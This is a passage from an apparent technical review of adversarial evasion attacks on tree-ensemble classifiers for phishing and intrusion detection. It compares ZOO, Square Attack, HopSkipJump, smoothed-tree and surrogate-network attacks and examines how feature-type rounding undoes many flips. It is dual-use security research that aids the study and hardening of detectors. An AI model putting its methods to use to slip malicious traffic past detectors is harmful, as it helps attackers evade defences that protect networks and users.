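| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
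| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |

ZOO and Square Attack each ran on 300 test rows. If the model classified 294 of them correctly at every budget, the index would be 0.980, and 299 correct rows would give 0.997. ZOO may therefore not have changed any XGBoost predictions on Phishing and HIKARI-2021. On UNSW-NB15 it had some effect, though much less than Square Attack.

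ZOO worked better on the random forests. Rajhans and Khawarey suggest that it benefits from a small number of features, and they compare the random forest's score under attack on UNSW-NB15 (0.949, 43 features) with that on NF-ToN-IoT (0.679, 10 features). The 0.949 conflicts with their results table, which has 0.806, and with their retraining experiment, where the baseline is 0.809. HIKARI-2021 also counts against this suggestion, because it has the most features of the four datasets and the random forest's score under ZOO is lowest there.

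They repeated the comparison between ZOO and Square Attack on XGBoost with five random seeds, each of which changed the data split, the model and the test sample. The average gap was 0.575 on Phishing, 0.534 on UNSW-NB15, 0.541 on NF-ToN-IoT and 0.537 on HIKARI-2021, with standard deviations of 0.035 or less. The gap therefore doesn't depend on one particular sample, although the single-run figure for Phishing, 0.618, is above that dataset's average. The repeated runs don't cover HopSkipJump, which ran on only 120 rows, or the random forests, so small differences in those columns of the table could be noise.

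### More queries did not help ZOO

To test whether ZOO needed more queries, Rajhans and Khawarey ran two ablations, each changing one setting. In the first, ZOO estimated the gradient for 12%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the features. XGBoost's index on Phishing stayed at 0.970 throughout, while the random forest's fell from 0.957 to 0.926. In the second, ZOO took 20, 50, 100 or 200 steps and re-estimated the whole gradient after each one. XGBoost's index stayed at 0.920, while the random forest's fell from 0.843 to 0.820. The second ablation used only 50 rows, which accounts for some of the difference between its indices and those in the first. XGBoost would have an index of 0.920 if it classified 46 of the 50 rows correctly at every budget.

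The results on UNSW-NB15 were more mixed. XGBoost's index fell from 0.964 to 0.852 as ZOO covered more of the features, so some of the finite differences were not zero. Extra steps did not systematically lower the index.

Rajhans and Khawarey go too far in concluding from the flat Phishing results that the failure is intrinsic to XGBoost's piecewise-constant output. A random forest's output is also piecewise constant, yet ZOO lowered the forest's index to 0.654 on HIKARI-2021. ZOO has also fooled an XGBoost credit model. The ablations do show that repeating an uninformative measurement doesn't make it informative, but neither varied the length of the finite-difference step, which determines whether a probe crosses a threshold.

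The same paper shows how much step length can matter. PGD is usually a stronger attack than FGSM, but against a neural network on UNSW-NB15 it was weaker at the default step of 0.01, with an index of 0.761 against FGSM's 0.713. With a step of 0.1, PGD's index fell to 0.674. These steps are the attack's own moves, not finite-difference probes. Varying ZOO's step length in the same way would have been more informative than increasing its number of steps tenfold.

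### No step or a random step

Rajhans and Khawarey's version of ZOO moves each feature according to the sign of its estimated gradient. They write that the attack fails because the finite differences are near zero inside a leaf, which turns the signed update into "effectively random noise".

But within a cell the difference should be exactly 0, as in the loan model, so a step along its sign leaves the feature unchanged. The step would be random only if the attack code replaced a zero sign with a random one or if the differences contained some noise. The written description of the attack includes neither. Rajhans and Khawarey have released their code, and the lines that handle a zero difference would show whether the step is random.

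The flat ablation curves fit a row that doesn't change better than one that changes at random. Square Attack also proposes random changes, but it keeps the useful ones and flips most of the XGBoost predictions on Phishing. Random signed steps without that selection would flip fewer predictions, but over 200 steps they would probably flip at least one out of 50.

Some features did move, however, as another part of the paper shows. Rajhans and Khawarey measured how ZOO changed each feature's contribution to the model's prediction, using a version of SHAP for trees. This method uses a feature's value only to compare it with thresholds, so the contributions can't change unless some feature crosses a threshold. For XGBoost, they changed on all four datasets.

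The Explainability Stability Index summarises these changes as 1 minus the ratio of the average change over the budgets to the change at the largest budget. If the change is complete at the smallest budget above zero and then stays constant, the trapezoidal rule on ten budgets gives an index of 1/18, or 0.056. XGBoost's index on HIKARI-2021 is 0.056. A few features that start right beside a threshold would produce this pattern, since a small step takes them across and a larger one crosses no more thresholds. Random noise that grew with the budget would normally cross more thresholds at 0.3 than at 0.033. The index therefore suggests that most features got no step and a few got an effective one, though this is an inference from a rounded number.

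It also weakens the paper's claim that ZOO substantially damages XGBoost's explanations even where it fails to change the predictions. The index is relative, as Rajhans and Khawarey acknowledge, so a tiny change that appears immediately gives the same low value as a large one.

HopSkipJump complicates the paper's advice on choosing an attack. The paper attributes ZOO's failure to its dependence on gradients and says that HopSkipJump needs no gradient information, yet it also describes a gradient estimation step in HopSkipJump. HopSkipJump was stronger than ZOO against XGBoost on all four datasets, with an index of 0.516 against ZOO's 0.973 on NF-ToN-IoT. Some of that advantage may come from the binary search alone, since the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the estimated direction. The results still count against narrow finite differences taken in the middle of a cell,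 but they don't show that gradient estimation in general fails on trees.

### What rounding would undo

None of the attacks restricted features to values their types allow. Rajhans and Khawarey say this and leave validity constraints to future work. The calculation below, which is not from their paper, uses only the size of the budget to work out what a type check would do for 0/1 features.

If a share $p$ of the rows has a 1, the column's standard deviation is

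$$\sqrt{p(1-p)} \le 0.5$$

with the maximum at $p = 0.5$. A budget of 0.3 standard deviations therefore moves the feature by at most 0.15 in its original units. A 0 becomes at most 0.15 and a 1 becomes at least 0.85, and rounding restores the original value every time. For a rare feature the range is even smaller. If 1% of the rows have a 1, the standard deviation is about 0.1 and the feature can move by 0.03.

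A feature with three consecutive whole-number values, such as −1, 0 and 1, has a standard deviation of at most 1. The attack can change it by at most 0.3, so rounding restores it too. For a count, rounding restores every changed value if the standard deviation is below about 1.67, since 0.3 standard deviations is then less than 0.5. A count with a standard deviation of 10 can change by 3, which rounding does not undo.

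This matters a lot for Phishing, whose features Rajhans and Khawarey describe as "binary/ternary". If that were true of all 48, rounding would undo every change that Square Attack made, and XGBoost's index would return from 0.362 to about 0.98. But the description is probably wrong for some columns. The earlier study names NumDash and PctExtResourceUrls as influential or unstable features, and these appear from their names to be a count of dashes and a percentage of external resources. That study also describes the dataset as 11,000 samples with 30 features, whereas Tan (2018), who published the data in *Phishing Dataset for Machine Learning*, lists 48 features from 10,000 pages. The columns are therefore most likely a mixture of types, and how much of the vulnerability remains after rounding depends on which ones Square Attack used. Rounding the saved adversarial rows and scoring them again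 would measure this.

Rajhans and Khawarey defend unconstrained changes on Phishing by pointing out that the attacker builds the web page and so controls most of its features. Their argument addresses whether the attacker can change a feature, but not which values the feature can take. For example, an attacker can add dashes to a web address, but the number of dashes must be a whole number, so it can't increase by 0.15.

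Rounding does less for the network datasets, where the problems are relations between columns and numeric codes. Byte counts vary so widely that 0.3 standard deviations can be thousands of bytes, so rounding to a whole byte changes almost nothing. Rajhans and Khawarey note that bytes and packets constrain each other because packets have physical size limits, so an attack that changes the two columns independently can describe traffic that no network could carry. Codes can be wrong even after rounding. Protocol number 6 is TCP and 17 is UDP. If half the flows in a table used each, the standard deviation would be 5.5 and the budget 1.65. An attack could then change a TCP flow's protocol number to 7.65, which rounds to 8, the number of an obsolete routing protocol.

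The accuracy figures also combine two kinds of error. An intruder succeeds when a malicious flow passes as benign, but usually not when a benign flow sets off an alarm, yet both errors lower the Robustness Index by the same amount. On NF-ToN-IoT, accuracy under Square Attack ended near one half, the share of each class in this sample. That would happen if the attack changed the predictions for nearly all the flows of one class and almost none of the other. If the affected flows were benign, the result would be weak evidence about evasion.

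Rajhans and Khawarey reverse the direction of the bound when they call their figures "conservative upper bounds on realistic adversarial difficulty". Attacks are easier without constraints, so the accuracy left after the best possible unconstrained attack is a lower bound on the accuracy left when the attacker must produce valid rows.

Phishing detectors are still easy to evade by another measure. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) assigns a cost to each feature change. The median minimum cost of evasion was 2 for logistic regression, random forest, gradient-boosted trees and XGBoost alike, although for some pages one of a few single changes of cost 1 was enough. XGBoost is no easier to evade than the random forest by this measure, so the large difference between them under Square Attack, 0.362 against 0.793 on Phishing, may have more to do with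 fractional values than with changes a phisher could make.

### Threshold placement as a possible cause

Rajhans and Khawarey attribute the difference between the two model types to averaging, which they say gives random forests smoother boundaries. But averaging trees produces just as many steps as summing them. The number and position of the thresholds are a more likely cause, although nobody has tested this on these models.

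The forests could have far more thresholds, because a tree of depth 12 can have up to 4,095 splits and a tree of depth 6 only 63. For 200 trees, the maximums are 819,000 and 12,600. The actual numbers are surely lower, but a short probe is more likely to cross a threshold when there are more of them, which would help ZOO against the forests. The experiment changed depth and model type together, so their effects can't be separated.

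The position of the split thresholds could explain why XGBoost did so well against ZOO and so badly against Square Attack on Phishing. Scikit-learn's forests place thresholds at midpoints, so a 0/1 column splits at 0.5, and no attack in this study could move a value that far. XGBoost's histogram mode, the default since version 2.0, can put the threshold on a data value instead. XGBoost sends a value left only if it is strictly below the threshold, so if the threshold is exactly 1, a 1 goes right but 0.999 goes left with the zeros. Even the smallest attack budget is then enough to move any 1 in that column across the threshold, although rounding would undo the change.

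ZOO would miss this jump because Rajhans and Khawarey's version replaces the published central differences with forward differences, which compare the current value only with a slightly larger one. At a value of 1, a forward difference checks, say, 1.0001, which is on the same side of the threshold, so the difference is 0. A central difference would also check 0.9999 and detect the jump, as it did in the loan model when the threshold was at 3. If this is what happened, the published form of ZOO might have done considerably better on the same XGBoost model.

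The Square Attack result fits this account. If XGBoost's accuracy on Phishing had fallen in a straight line from 0.98 to zero, the index would be 0.49. The actual index was 0.362, so a good part of the loss came at small budgets, as it would if many values lay right next to a threshold. But threshold position can't fully explain the results, because on UNSW-NB15 Square Attack damaged the random forest even more than XGBoost, and the forest's accuracy was close to zero at budgets above 0.167. Perhaps the forest's large number of thresholds becomes a weakness when many features are continuous.

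Both ideas are easy to check by printing the trained models' thresholds, counting how many test values lie on or just beside a threshold, and rerunning ZOO with central differences and several step lengths.

### Retraining on Square Attack examples

Rajhans and Khawarey also tried to make the models more robust. They generated Square Attack examples at the full budget of 0.3, added one correctly labelled example to the training data for every four original rows, and retrained the models.

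XGBoost on Phishing gained the most from retraining. Its index under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, close to the random forest's 0.769 before retraining, and its accuracy without an attack fell by only 0.001. (These starting values differ from those in the table above by 0.010 for XGBoost and 0.024 for the forest, which gives an idea of the variation between runs.) On UNSW-NB15, XGBoost gained 0.075 and the random forest rose from 0.184 to 0.340, but at the largest budget the forest still classified only 7% of the rows correctly. On Phishing, the forest got worse, falling from 0.769 to 0.720. Rajhans and Khawarey think a budget of 0.3 was too aggressive for a model that was already fairly robust.

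The paper suggests that the new examples force XGBoost into a smoother partition of the input space. The position of the thresholds could explain the gain on Phishing more specifically. The added rows keep the labels of the original rows but contain values such as 0.85 in columns that previously held only 0 and 1. A threshold at exactly 1 now separates 0.85 from 1, which is seldom useful, so training may move it down into the gap between values altered from 0 and those altered from 1. Square Attack can then no longer cross it within the same budget.

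After retraining, ZOO's index against XGBoost on Phishing fell from 0.977 to 0.928, so the more robust model was slightly easier for ZOO to fool. Rajhans and Khawarey again attribute the drop to a smoother surface. It would also be consistent with the model having new thresholds among the added fractional values, some of them just above the value where a forward probe starts.

If the gain on Phishing comes mostly from 0/1 columns, retraining has corrected the model's behaviour on rows that no web page can produce. That would explain why ordinary accuracy barely fell, but it would also mean that retraining does little to stop a phisher who makes only valid changes. There is some sign of a broader improvement on UNSW-NB15, where XGBoost's index also rose by 0.045 under ZOO and by 0.081 under HopSkipJump, although neither attack had supplied training examples. However, those attacks also ignore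 feature types, and the HopSkipJump figure comes from a single run on 120 rows.

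## Smoothing the trees so that a gradient exists

ZOO and NES leave the tree ensemble as it is and query it at nearby points. An attacker who has the model file can read every threshold and leaf value, build a smooth copy of the model, and compute an exact gradient on the copy. Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022) call this the Smoothed Tree Attack (STA) in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*. The attack follows the copy's gradient, but it succeeds only if the original ensemble misclassifies the row it finds.

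*FOCUS* (Lucic and Haned, 2019) had already applied this smoothing to trained trees to generate counterfactual explanations, which identify what change would have led to a rejected applicant's approval.

### From a split to a slope

An ordinary split sends the whole row to one child. STA gives each child a share. With $x_j$ for the feature and $v$ for the threshold, the child for larger values gets

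$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x_j - v)/(\tau\sigma_j)}}$$

and the other child gets $1 - q$. Here $\sigma_j$ is the feature's standard deviation in the training data and $\tau$ is the temperature, which the attacker chooses. Each leaf's weight is the product of the shares along its path, and the tree returns the weighted average of its leaf values:

$$\tilde f_t(x) = \sum_{p} v_p\, w_p(x), \qquad w_p(x) = \prod_{l \in p} q_{p,l}(x)$$

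where $p$ runs over the paths, $v_p$ is the value of the leaf at the end of a path, and $q_{p,l}$ is the share that the path's branch gets at split $l$. If a row gives 0.92 to the branch for 2.5 or more late payments and then 0.88 to the branch for incomes below 32, the leaf at the end has a weight of 0.81. In the original tree that weight would be 1 and every other leaf would have 0.

The attack needs no retraining and keeps all the thresholds and leaf values. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the smoothed copy approaches the original trees. The curve of a single smoothed split resembles the average over noisy inputs that NES estimates, but the attacker computes it from a formula instead of using queries.

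### Low and high temperature in the loan model

The late-payments tree in the loan model gives −0.6 below 2.5 late payments and +0.4 otherwise. Its smoothed version is $-0.6 + q$, with slope

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{\tau\sigma}$$

Suppose the standard deviations are 2 for late payments, 10 for income and 0.5 for the guarantor column. For the applicant (3, 30, 0), whom the original model scores at 0.9, the smoothed model gives:

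| Temperature | Share of the upper branch | Slope, late payments | Score of the whole smoothed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | practically 1 | practically 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | practically 1 | 0.0000000007 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

At temperatures of 0.01 and below, the copy matches the original but is just as flat around this applicant. In 32-bit arithmetic, which is common on graphics cards, $q$ rounds to exactly 1 and the computed slope is 0, so the attack stays where it started, as ZOO did. At a temperature of 1, every feature has a usable slope, but the copy has lost most of the original's score because each tree now blends its two leaves.

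At each step, the attack subtracts the gradient of the smoothed score from the row. At a temperature of 0.1, late payments go from 3 to 2.65 and then to 1.56, where the bank's model accepts the row. At a temperature of 1, the smoothed score changes fastest with the guarantor column, and one step leads to (2.88, 30.01, 0.24). The smoothed model scores this row at −0.05 and accepts it, but the bank's model still scores it at 0.9, so an attack that checked only the smoothed model would stop there and fail. If the attack continues until the bank's model accepts the row, late payments drop below 2.5 on the fifth step.

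FOCUS has this rule in its loss function. The term that pushes towards a new prediction takes its gradient from the smoothed model, but it switches off only when the original model's prediction changes. The two models agreed on only 70% to 95% of rows, depending on the dataset, model type and distance. After tuning the settings for each of 42 combinations, Lucic and Haned still found a counterfactual for every row. A rough approximation can therefore be good enough if the stopping condition uses the original model's prediction.

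A rescaled softsign function can replace the sigmoid. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) proposes it for training trees because its slope fades more slowly with distance from the threshold. In the loan example at a temperature of 0.01, softsign would give the upper branch a share of 0.98 and a slope of about 0.04, which an attack could follow. However, the shares also approach 0 and 1 more slowly, and the resulting small errors could add up in a large ensemble.

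### Sampling, noise and percentile budgets

In a smoothed tree every leaf has some weight, so an exact gradient involves every node. STA has an exhaustive variant that does this calculation and a faster one that follows a single path through each tree. The faster variant relies on the log-derivative trick, which rewrites the derivative of a weight as the weight times the derivative of its logarithm:

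$$\nabla \tilde f_t(x) = \sum_{p} w_p(x)\, v_p\, \nabla \log w_p(x)$$

The weights add up to 1, so the right-hand side is an average over paths. To sample a path, the attack walks down the tree and picks a branch at random at each split, using the shares as probabilities. The logarithm turns the product along the path into a sum with one term for each split.

In the late-payments tree at a temperature of 0.1, the walk takes the upper branch 92% of the time and returns a slope of 0.15. Otherwise it takes the lower branch and returns 2.77. The average over many walks is the exact slope, 0.35. Castiglione and colleagues found that one walk per tree was enough, and suspect that the errors average out over the many trees in an ensemble.

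STA can also add noise to the search, because the smoothed surface still has nearly flat areas where a gradient search can get stuck, and the shortest route to a different prediction may first lead in the wrong direction. To add the noise, STA picks one feature at random at each step and multiplies it by a number close to 1. Changing a single feature suits trees because every wall between cells is perpendicular to one feature's axis. Multiplying keeps the noise in proportion to the feature's size, but it also leaves 0 at 0, so the noise could never change the value for a loan applicant with no guarantor.

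The perturbation budget is measured in percentiles. A tolerance of 0.2 lets each feature move by up to 20 percentile points in either direction, so someone with a median income can move anywhere from the 30th to the 70th percentile. The attack converts percentiles to values by sorting the training data and interpolating between neighbouring values. This makes the budget independent of the features' units. The budgets in the experiments are wide. At a tolerance of 0.5, a person with a median income can get any income in the data, and all the other features can move just as far at the same time.

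The published update rule depends on units because it adds the raw gradient to the row. If the loan model measured income in euros instead of thousands of euros, the slope would be 1,000 times smaller and the distance to the threshold 1,000 times larger. Even in thousands, the two steps at a temperature of 0.1 move income only from 30 to 30.13. An implementation would have to rescale the steps so that the attack could meaningfully change columns with a wide range of values.

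### Results on three public datasets

Castiglione and colleagues attacked random forests and XGBoost models trained on three datasets: German Credit (credit risk), Adult (whether a person has a high salary) and Breast Cancer. The forests had 100 trees with a maximum depth of 4, and they left the other model settings at their defaults. They used three-fold cross-validation and attacked the held-out rows in each fold.

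They compared STA with NES, with uniformly random changes, and with GenAttack, a genetic algorithm that mutates and recombines a population of candidate rows. GenAttack uses the model's scores but does not estimate a gradient. The table shows the percentage accuracy that remained at a tolerance of 0.2. The STA figures are for the exhaustive variant.

| Model | Dataset | No attack | STA | NES | GenAttack |
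|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Adult | 85.28 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| XGBoost | German Credit | 75.29 | 42.29 | 41.49 | 25.39 |
| XGBoost | Breast Cancer | 95.95 | 7.56 | 9.14 | 7.38 |
| Random forest | Adult | 77.59 | 7.07 | 7.24 | 7.63 |
| Random forest | German Credit | 71.89 | 44.80 | 45.60 | 42.90 |
| Random forest | Breast Cancer | 95.43 | 7.38 | 10.55 | 8.09 |

The three attacks perform similarly on most rows of the table. If Breast Cancer is the common version with 569 cases, STA and GenAttack differ by a single case on XGBoost. On the forests, the variant that samples paths was at most 1.6 points worse than the exhaustive one at this tolerance.

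The exception is XGBoost on German Credit, where GenAttack did much better than both gradient-based attacks, possibly because most of that dataset's columns are categorical. If the categories were encoded as numbers in an arbitrary order, the gradient only indicates whether to move up or down that order, whereas a mutation can jump to any category. Castiglione and colleagues don't describe how they encoded these columns, so this explanation is a guess.

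Adding noise to STA closes part of the gap. In a separate test on the same XGBoost model, noise lowered the remaining accuracy from 42.49% to 36.28% at a tolerance of 0.2, and from 19.39% to 14.49% at 0.5, where GenAttack reached 14.29%. STA's figures in the main comparison are close to the noise-free ones, so Castiglione and colleagues probably ran it without noise there. With XGBoost, noise lowered the remaining accuracy on Adult from 0.87% to 0.56% and made almost no difference on Breast Cancer. The German Credit figures varied by about 8 to 12 points between folds, so the size of the improvement there is uncertain, but noise helped at all three tolerances and on both model types.

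The temperature test shows the same trade-off as the loan model. A temperature of 0.1 usually worked better than 0.001, at which the sigmoids are almost flat. On German Credit, a temperature of 1 did badly because rows that fooled the smoothed model often didn't fool the original. The best value depends on the dataset, and Castiglione and colleagues chose it by trying four values from 0.001 to 1. All trees in an ensemble share one temperature, which may suit forests better than boosted trees. *Improving Random Forests by Smoothing* (2025), which smooths forests to make them more accurate, argues that boosting would need a separate calibration for each tree because each tree corrects the errors of the ones before it.

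STA's clearest advantage is speed. On the random forests, the exhaustive variant was more than 10 times faster than NES and more than 100 times faster than GenAttack, and the sampling variant was another 2 to 8 times faster. The trees in these forests had a depth of 4 and so at most 16 leaves each, which left the exhaustive variant little to compute. In a tree of depth 12, it could have to process 4,096 leaves, while a sampled path would still pass only 12 splits. Sampling should therefore help more on deep trees, although the timings don't include them.

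### Estimated gradients can work on trees

Rajhans and Khawarey blamed ZOO's failure against XGBoost on gradient estimation. NES also estimates gradients, yet it brought XGBoost's accuracy on Adult below 1%, while random changes of the same maximum size left it at 44.66%.

Some of that difference may arise because NES tries many points per row, while the random baseline may have tried only one. The budgets were also much wider than the 0.3 standard deviations in Rajhans and Khawarey's experiments. Castiglione and colleagues don't report how widely NES sampled, and in the loan model the sampling width determined whether NES found any slope. Still, gradient estimation can succeed on an unmodified tree ensemble, so ZOO's very short probes explain its failure better than its use of estimated gradients does.

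### The feature types remain unprotected

STA supplies the missing gradient but does not keep values valid for their feature types. After the two successful steps in the loan model, the row is (1.56, 30.13, 0.001), which has a fractional number of late payments and an impossible guarantor value. The noise also makes counts fractional, since multiplying 3 late payments by 0.9 gives 2.7.

The percentile budget doesn't prevent this, and its interpolation can make the limits fractional too. If five applicants have 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 late payments, moving down 20 percentile points from 3 gives a limit of 2.2. In a large table, most neighbouring values in a sorted count column are equal, so the limits will usually be whole numbers, but the attack can still choose any value between them, including fractions.

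How much this affects the results depends on the dataset. The common version of Breast Cancer contains real-valued measurements, so fractions are valid. Adult and German Credit consist mostly of whole numbers and categories, and the published accuracies don't separate valid rows from rows with values of the wrong type. Rounding might preserve many of the flips in numeric columns with a wide range, because 20 percentile points of age span many whole years, but it could undo others. Castiglione and colleagues don't test this. Lucic and Haned avoided part of the problem by removing all categorical features from their datasets, but their method also has no step that keeps counts whole.

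### Neural imitations of tree ensembles

Smoothing requires the model file. More recent attacks often use a neural network as the differentiable stand-in, and training one requires only queries to the model or similar training data. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to reproduce XGBoost's output probabilities on two network intrusion datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT. They ran 50 steps of PGD on the network and then gave the resulting rows to XGBoost.

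On N-BaIoT, with a budget of 0.1 standard deviations per feature, the attack changed 52 percentage points more of XGBoost's predictions than random noise of the same size did. On CIC-IDS2017, the largest gap was 38.5 points, at a budget of 0.3. The comparison with noise is needed because XGBoost is also sensitive to undirected changes. At a budget of 0.5 on N-BaIoT, noise alone changed 26.1% of its predictions, while the attack changed 64.7%.

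The network agreed with the model it imitated on about 98% to 99% of unaltered rows. This is weak evidence of close imitation, because two models that both classify nearly every row correctly must agree on nearly every row, wherever their decision boundaries lie. The success of the transferred rows is better evidence that the imitation was useful. Like STA, this attack did not enforce feature types, and Nassiri and colleagues say that their results don't establish that the altered rows correspond to possible network traffic.

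An attacker who sees only the target's labels can train the stand-in on them. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) describes this setup for malware detection, with a random forest of 200 trees as the target. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) instead generates FGSM and PGD examples on a separate convolutional network, which is not trained to imitate the target, and passes them to a random forest.

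These attacks weaken an argument for using trees as a defence. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026), an intrusion detection design, adds XGBoost and LightGBM to its ensemble partly because gradient directions computed against trees are "largely uninformative". This description is true of the trees' original step function, but an attacker can compute the direction on a smoothed copy or a neural network.

An attack on a stand-in model can also enforce validity rules. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked several neural networks with a method that combines gradient steps with a search and respects each dataset's constraints. They then tested the resulting rows on tree ensembles. On LCLD, a credit dataset, XGBoost correctly identified 67.9% of positive cases before the attack. Rows made against a neural network called VIME lowered this to 10.2%,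 about the same as attacking XGBoost directly (10.3%), which had to be done with the search alone.

VIME was a much poorer stand-in on the other two datasets. On URL, a phishing dataset, rows made against VIME lowered XGBoost's figure from 97.4% to 72.9%, while the direct attack lowered it to 16.3%. On WIDS, a hospital dataset, the figure fell from 80.4% to 66.5%, compared with 35.7% under the direct attack. The choice of network also matters within a dataset. On LCLD, rows made against the STG network left XGBoost at 58.5%, but STG itself still classified 52.6% of them correctly, so many of those rows failed even against the model they were made for.

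## Boundary attacks on a CatBoost intrusion detector

Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump need neither a gradient nor a stand-in model, so they can run against any tree ensemble that returns labels. Silva and colleagues ran both against a CatBoost model, with and without type correction. Comparing the results gives a rough idea of how many label flips depended on values the features cannot take.

### The detector and the attacks

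The experiment demonstrated AURORA, an open-source tool that runs several attacks on a tabular model and condenses the results into a robustness score. The data came from GeNIS, a network traffic dataset that, according to *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025), represents small and medium-sized organisations. Class 0 is benign traffic and the other three classes are kinds of attack. The model had four features:

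- SrcBytes: the number of bytes the source sent, an integer.
- SIntPktMax: the longest gap between two packets from the source, a real number.
- Proto: the protocol, a one-hot group.
- State: the state of the connection, such as RST for a connection that one side reset, also a one-hot group.

Silva and colleagues dropped the column that their feature selection had ranked highest, a count of connections that share a service and a source address, because they expected it to generalise badly to new hosts. Without it, CatBoost still classified 99.74% of the test data correctly, using 1,000 boosting rounds and a depth of 6.

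The experiment used 1,000 test rows, of which the model labelled 263 as benign and 737 as attacks. The goal of the untargeted attacks was to change every row's label to any other. The goal of the targeted attacks was to make the 737 attack rows pass as benign, which is what an intruder wants.

The type correction runs once, after the attack finishes. It rounds SrcBytes to a whole number and, in each one-hot group, sets the largest column to 1 and the others to 0. A fourth method, A2PM from *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns* (2022), needs no correction because it makes only changes that fit the feature types.

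| Attack | Untargeted, original | Untargeted, corrected | Targeted, original | Targeted, corrected | Time, untargeted and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 9.4% | 100% | 12.2% | 422 s |
| HopSkipJump | 81.8% | 42.9% | 100% | 48.3% | 196 s |
| ZOO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.2 s |
| A2PM | – | 89.2% | – | 84.5% | 0.17 s |

The untargeted columns give the misclassification rate, which is the share of the 1,000 rows whose predicted class changed. The targeted columns give the share of the 737 attack rows that ended up classified as benign.

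Correcting invalid feature values removed nearly half of HopSkipJump's untargeted flips and about 86% of Boundary Attack's. A2PM, which used only the allowed types, changed more predictions than either attack did without restrictions and was more than 1,000 times faster than HopSkipJump.

The untargeted rates include errors that would not help an intruder. In its original form, HopSkipJump changed 818 labels, but only 737 rows started with an attack label, so at least 81 changes were false alarms on benign traffic. A2PM caused at least 155 such false alarms.

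Boundary Attack did better with a target, which is odd because an untargeted attack accepts every label that a targeted one accepts. In its original form, the untargeted attack changed 688 labels, so it failed on at least 49 attack rows that the targeted version turned benign. Silva and colleagues suggest that aiming for the benign class is easier than aiming for the nearest class. Because the untargeted search missed these solutions, its success rates understate how easily the model can be fooled, even in continuous space.

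### ZOO failed on a neural network too

ZOO changed no predictions. Its published step of 0.0001 would explain this on a tree ensemble, as it did in the loan model. But *Robust Machine Learning Against Adversarial Attacks* (Silva, 2025), the master's dissertation in which AURORA originated, also tested ZOO against a neural network trained on GeNIS, and ZOO again produced no adversarial examples. A neural network has a gradient, so flat cells can't explain that failure.

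Silva thinks ZOO probably needed more queries than it got. That may be true for the neural network, but it is less convincing for CatBoost, because extra steps didn't help ZOO against XGBoost on Phishing. Still, ZOO ran for only about 2 milliseconds per row on the four-feature CatBoost model, compared with almost 200 for HopSkipJump. Because ZOO's default settings also fail on a smooth model, its zero in the table is weak evidence about trees.

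### One-hot columns that hold 247,739

HopSkipJump's binary search was bound to leave fractions in the one-hot columns, but Silva and colleagues found far larger values. In the uncorrected examples, values in the State columns reached 247,739 and averaged more than 700 in each column. Each column was nonzero in about 800 rows, so nearly every row that the attack changed described a connection in all states at once. The State columns had more than 8,000 nonzero entries in total, whereas 1,000 valid rows would have exactly 1,000.

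A likely explanation is that the attack used one range of values for the whole table. HopSkipJump comes from image classification, where every pixel has the same limits. In Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.robustness.attackers.classification.hop_skip_jump*, for example, the code takes the smallest and largest numbers anywhere in the data and draws a random starting row with every column between them. If the largest number in the table is a byte count of 247,739, a State column can start at 180,000. The code also clips every later step to the same two limits, so a 0/1 column can still take values outside the range 0 to 1.

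The binary search then pulls the starting row towards the original, but it stops once it has narrowed the position to about a thousandth of the line between them, which for a value of 247,739 is still 248. Later rounds can lower the value further, or raise it again when the attack takes a step.

The fact that 247,739 is a whole number also supports this explanation, because a limit copied from a column of byte counts would be whole, while a random draw almost never would. This remains a hypothesis for AURORA, because its attacks come from a different library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). If 247,739 is the largest entry in the 1,000 clean rows, that would all but confirm it.

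The size of these values makes no difference to the model. The State columns contain only 0 and 1 in the training data, so every threshold lies between them, and a value of 2 takes the same path as 247,739. The number of columns above their thresholds does matter. Ten State columns have 1,024 combinations of high and low, and only the ten with exactly one high column are valid. Training did not determine how the model should treat the other 1,014, which may be why both targeted attacks reached 100%.

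### How correction after the search loses flips

Suppose State had three columns and the original row was [1, 0, 0]. The attack starts from a random row with 90,000, 200,000 and 150,000 in these columns and moves towards the original. At a fraction $t$ of the way from the original to the random row, the columns hold

$$(1 - t + 90{,}000\,t,\;\; 200{,}000\,t,\;\; 150{,}000\,t)$$

If the threshold for each column is 0.5, the second column crosses it at $t = 0.0000025$, where the row is about [1.2, 0.5, 0.4]. The row now represents a connection in two states, and the model may change its prediction. But the first column is still the largest, so correction turns the row back into [1, 0, 0] and undoes any change in the prediction.

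Farther along the line, from about $t = 0.000009$, the second column is the largest and correction gives [0, 1, 0] instead. This is a valid change of state, but the attack never queried the model with the corrected row. The second column is the largest because its random starting value happened to be the highest, and whether the corrected row fools the model is a matter of chance.

Silva and colleagues report distances that increase by two for each one-hot group that switches category. The median distance among successful corrected examples is 4.0 for HopSkipJump, which corresponds to a change of both protocol and state, and 2.0 for Boundary Attack, which corresponds to one changed category. Silva and colleagues attribute the difference to Boundary Attack's tendency to stay closer to the original row. If they are right, correction would more often return its examples to the original row,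 which would also explain why Boundary Attack lost more flips.

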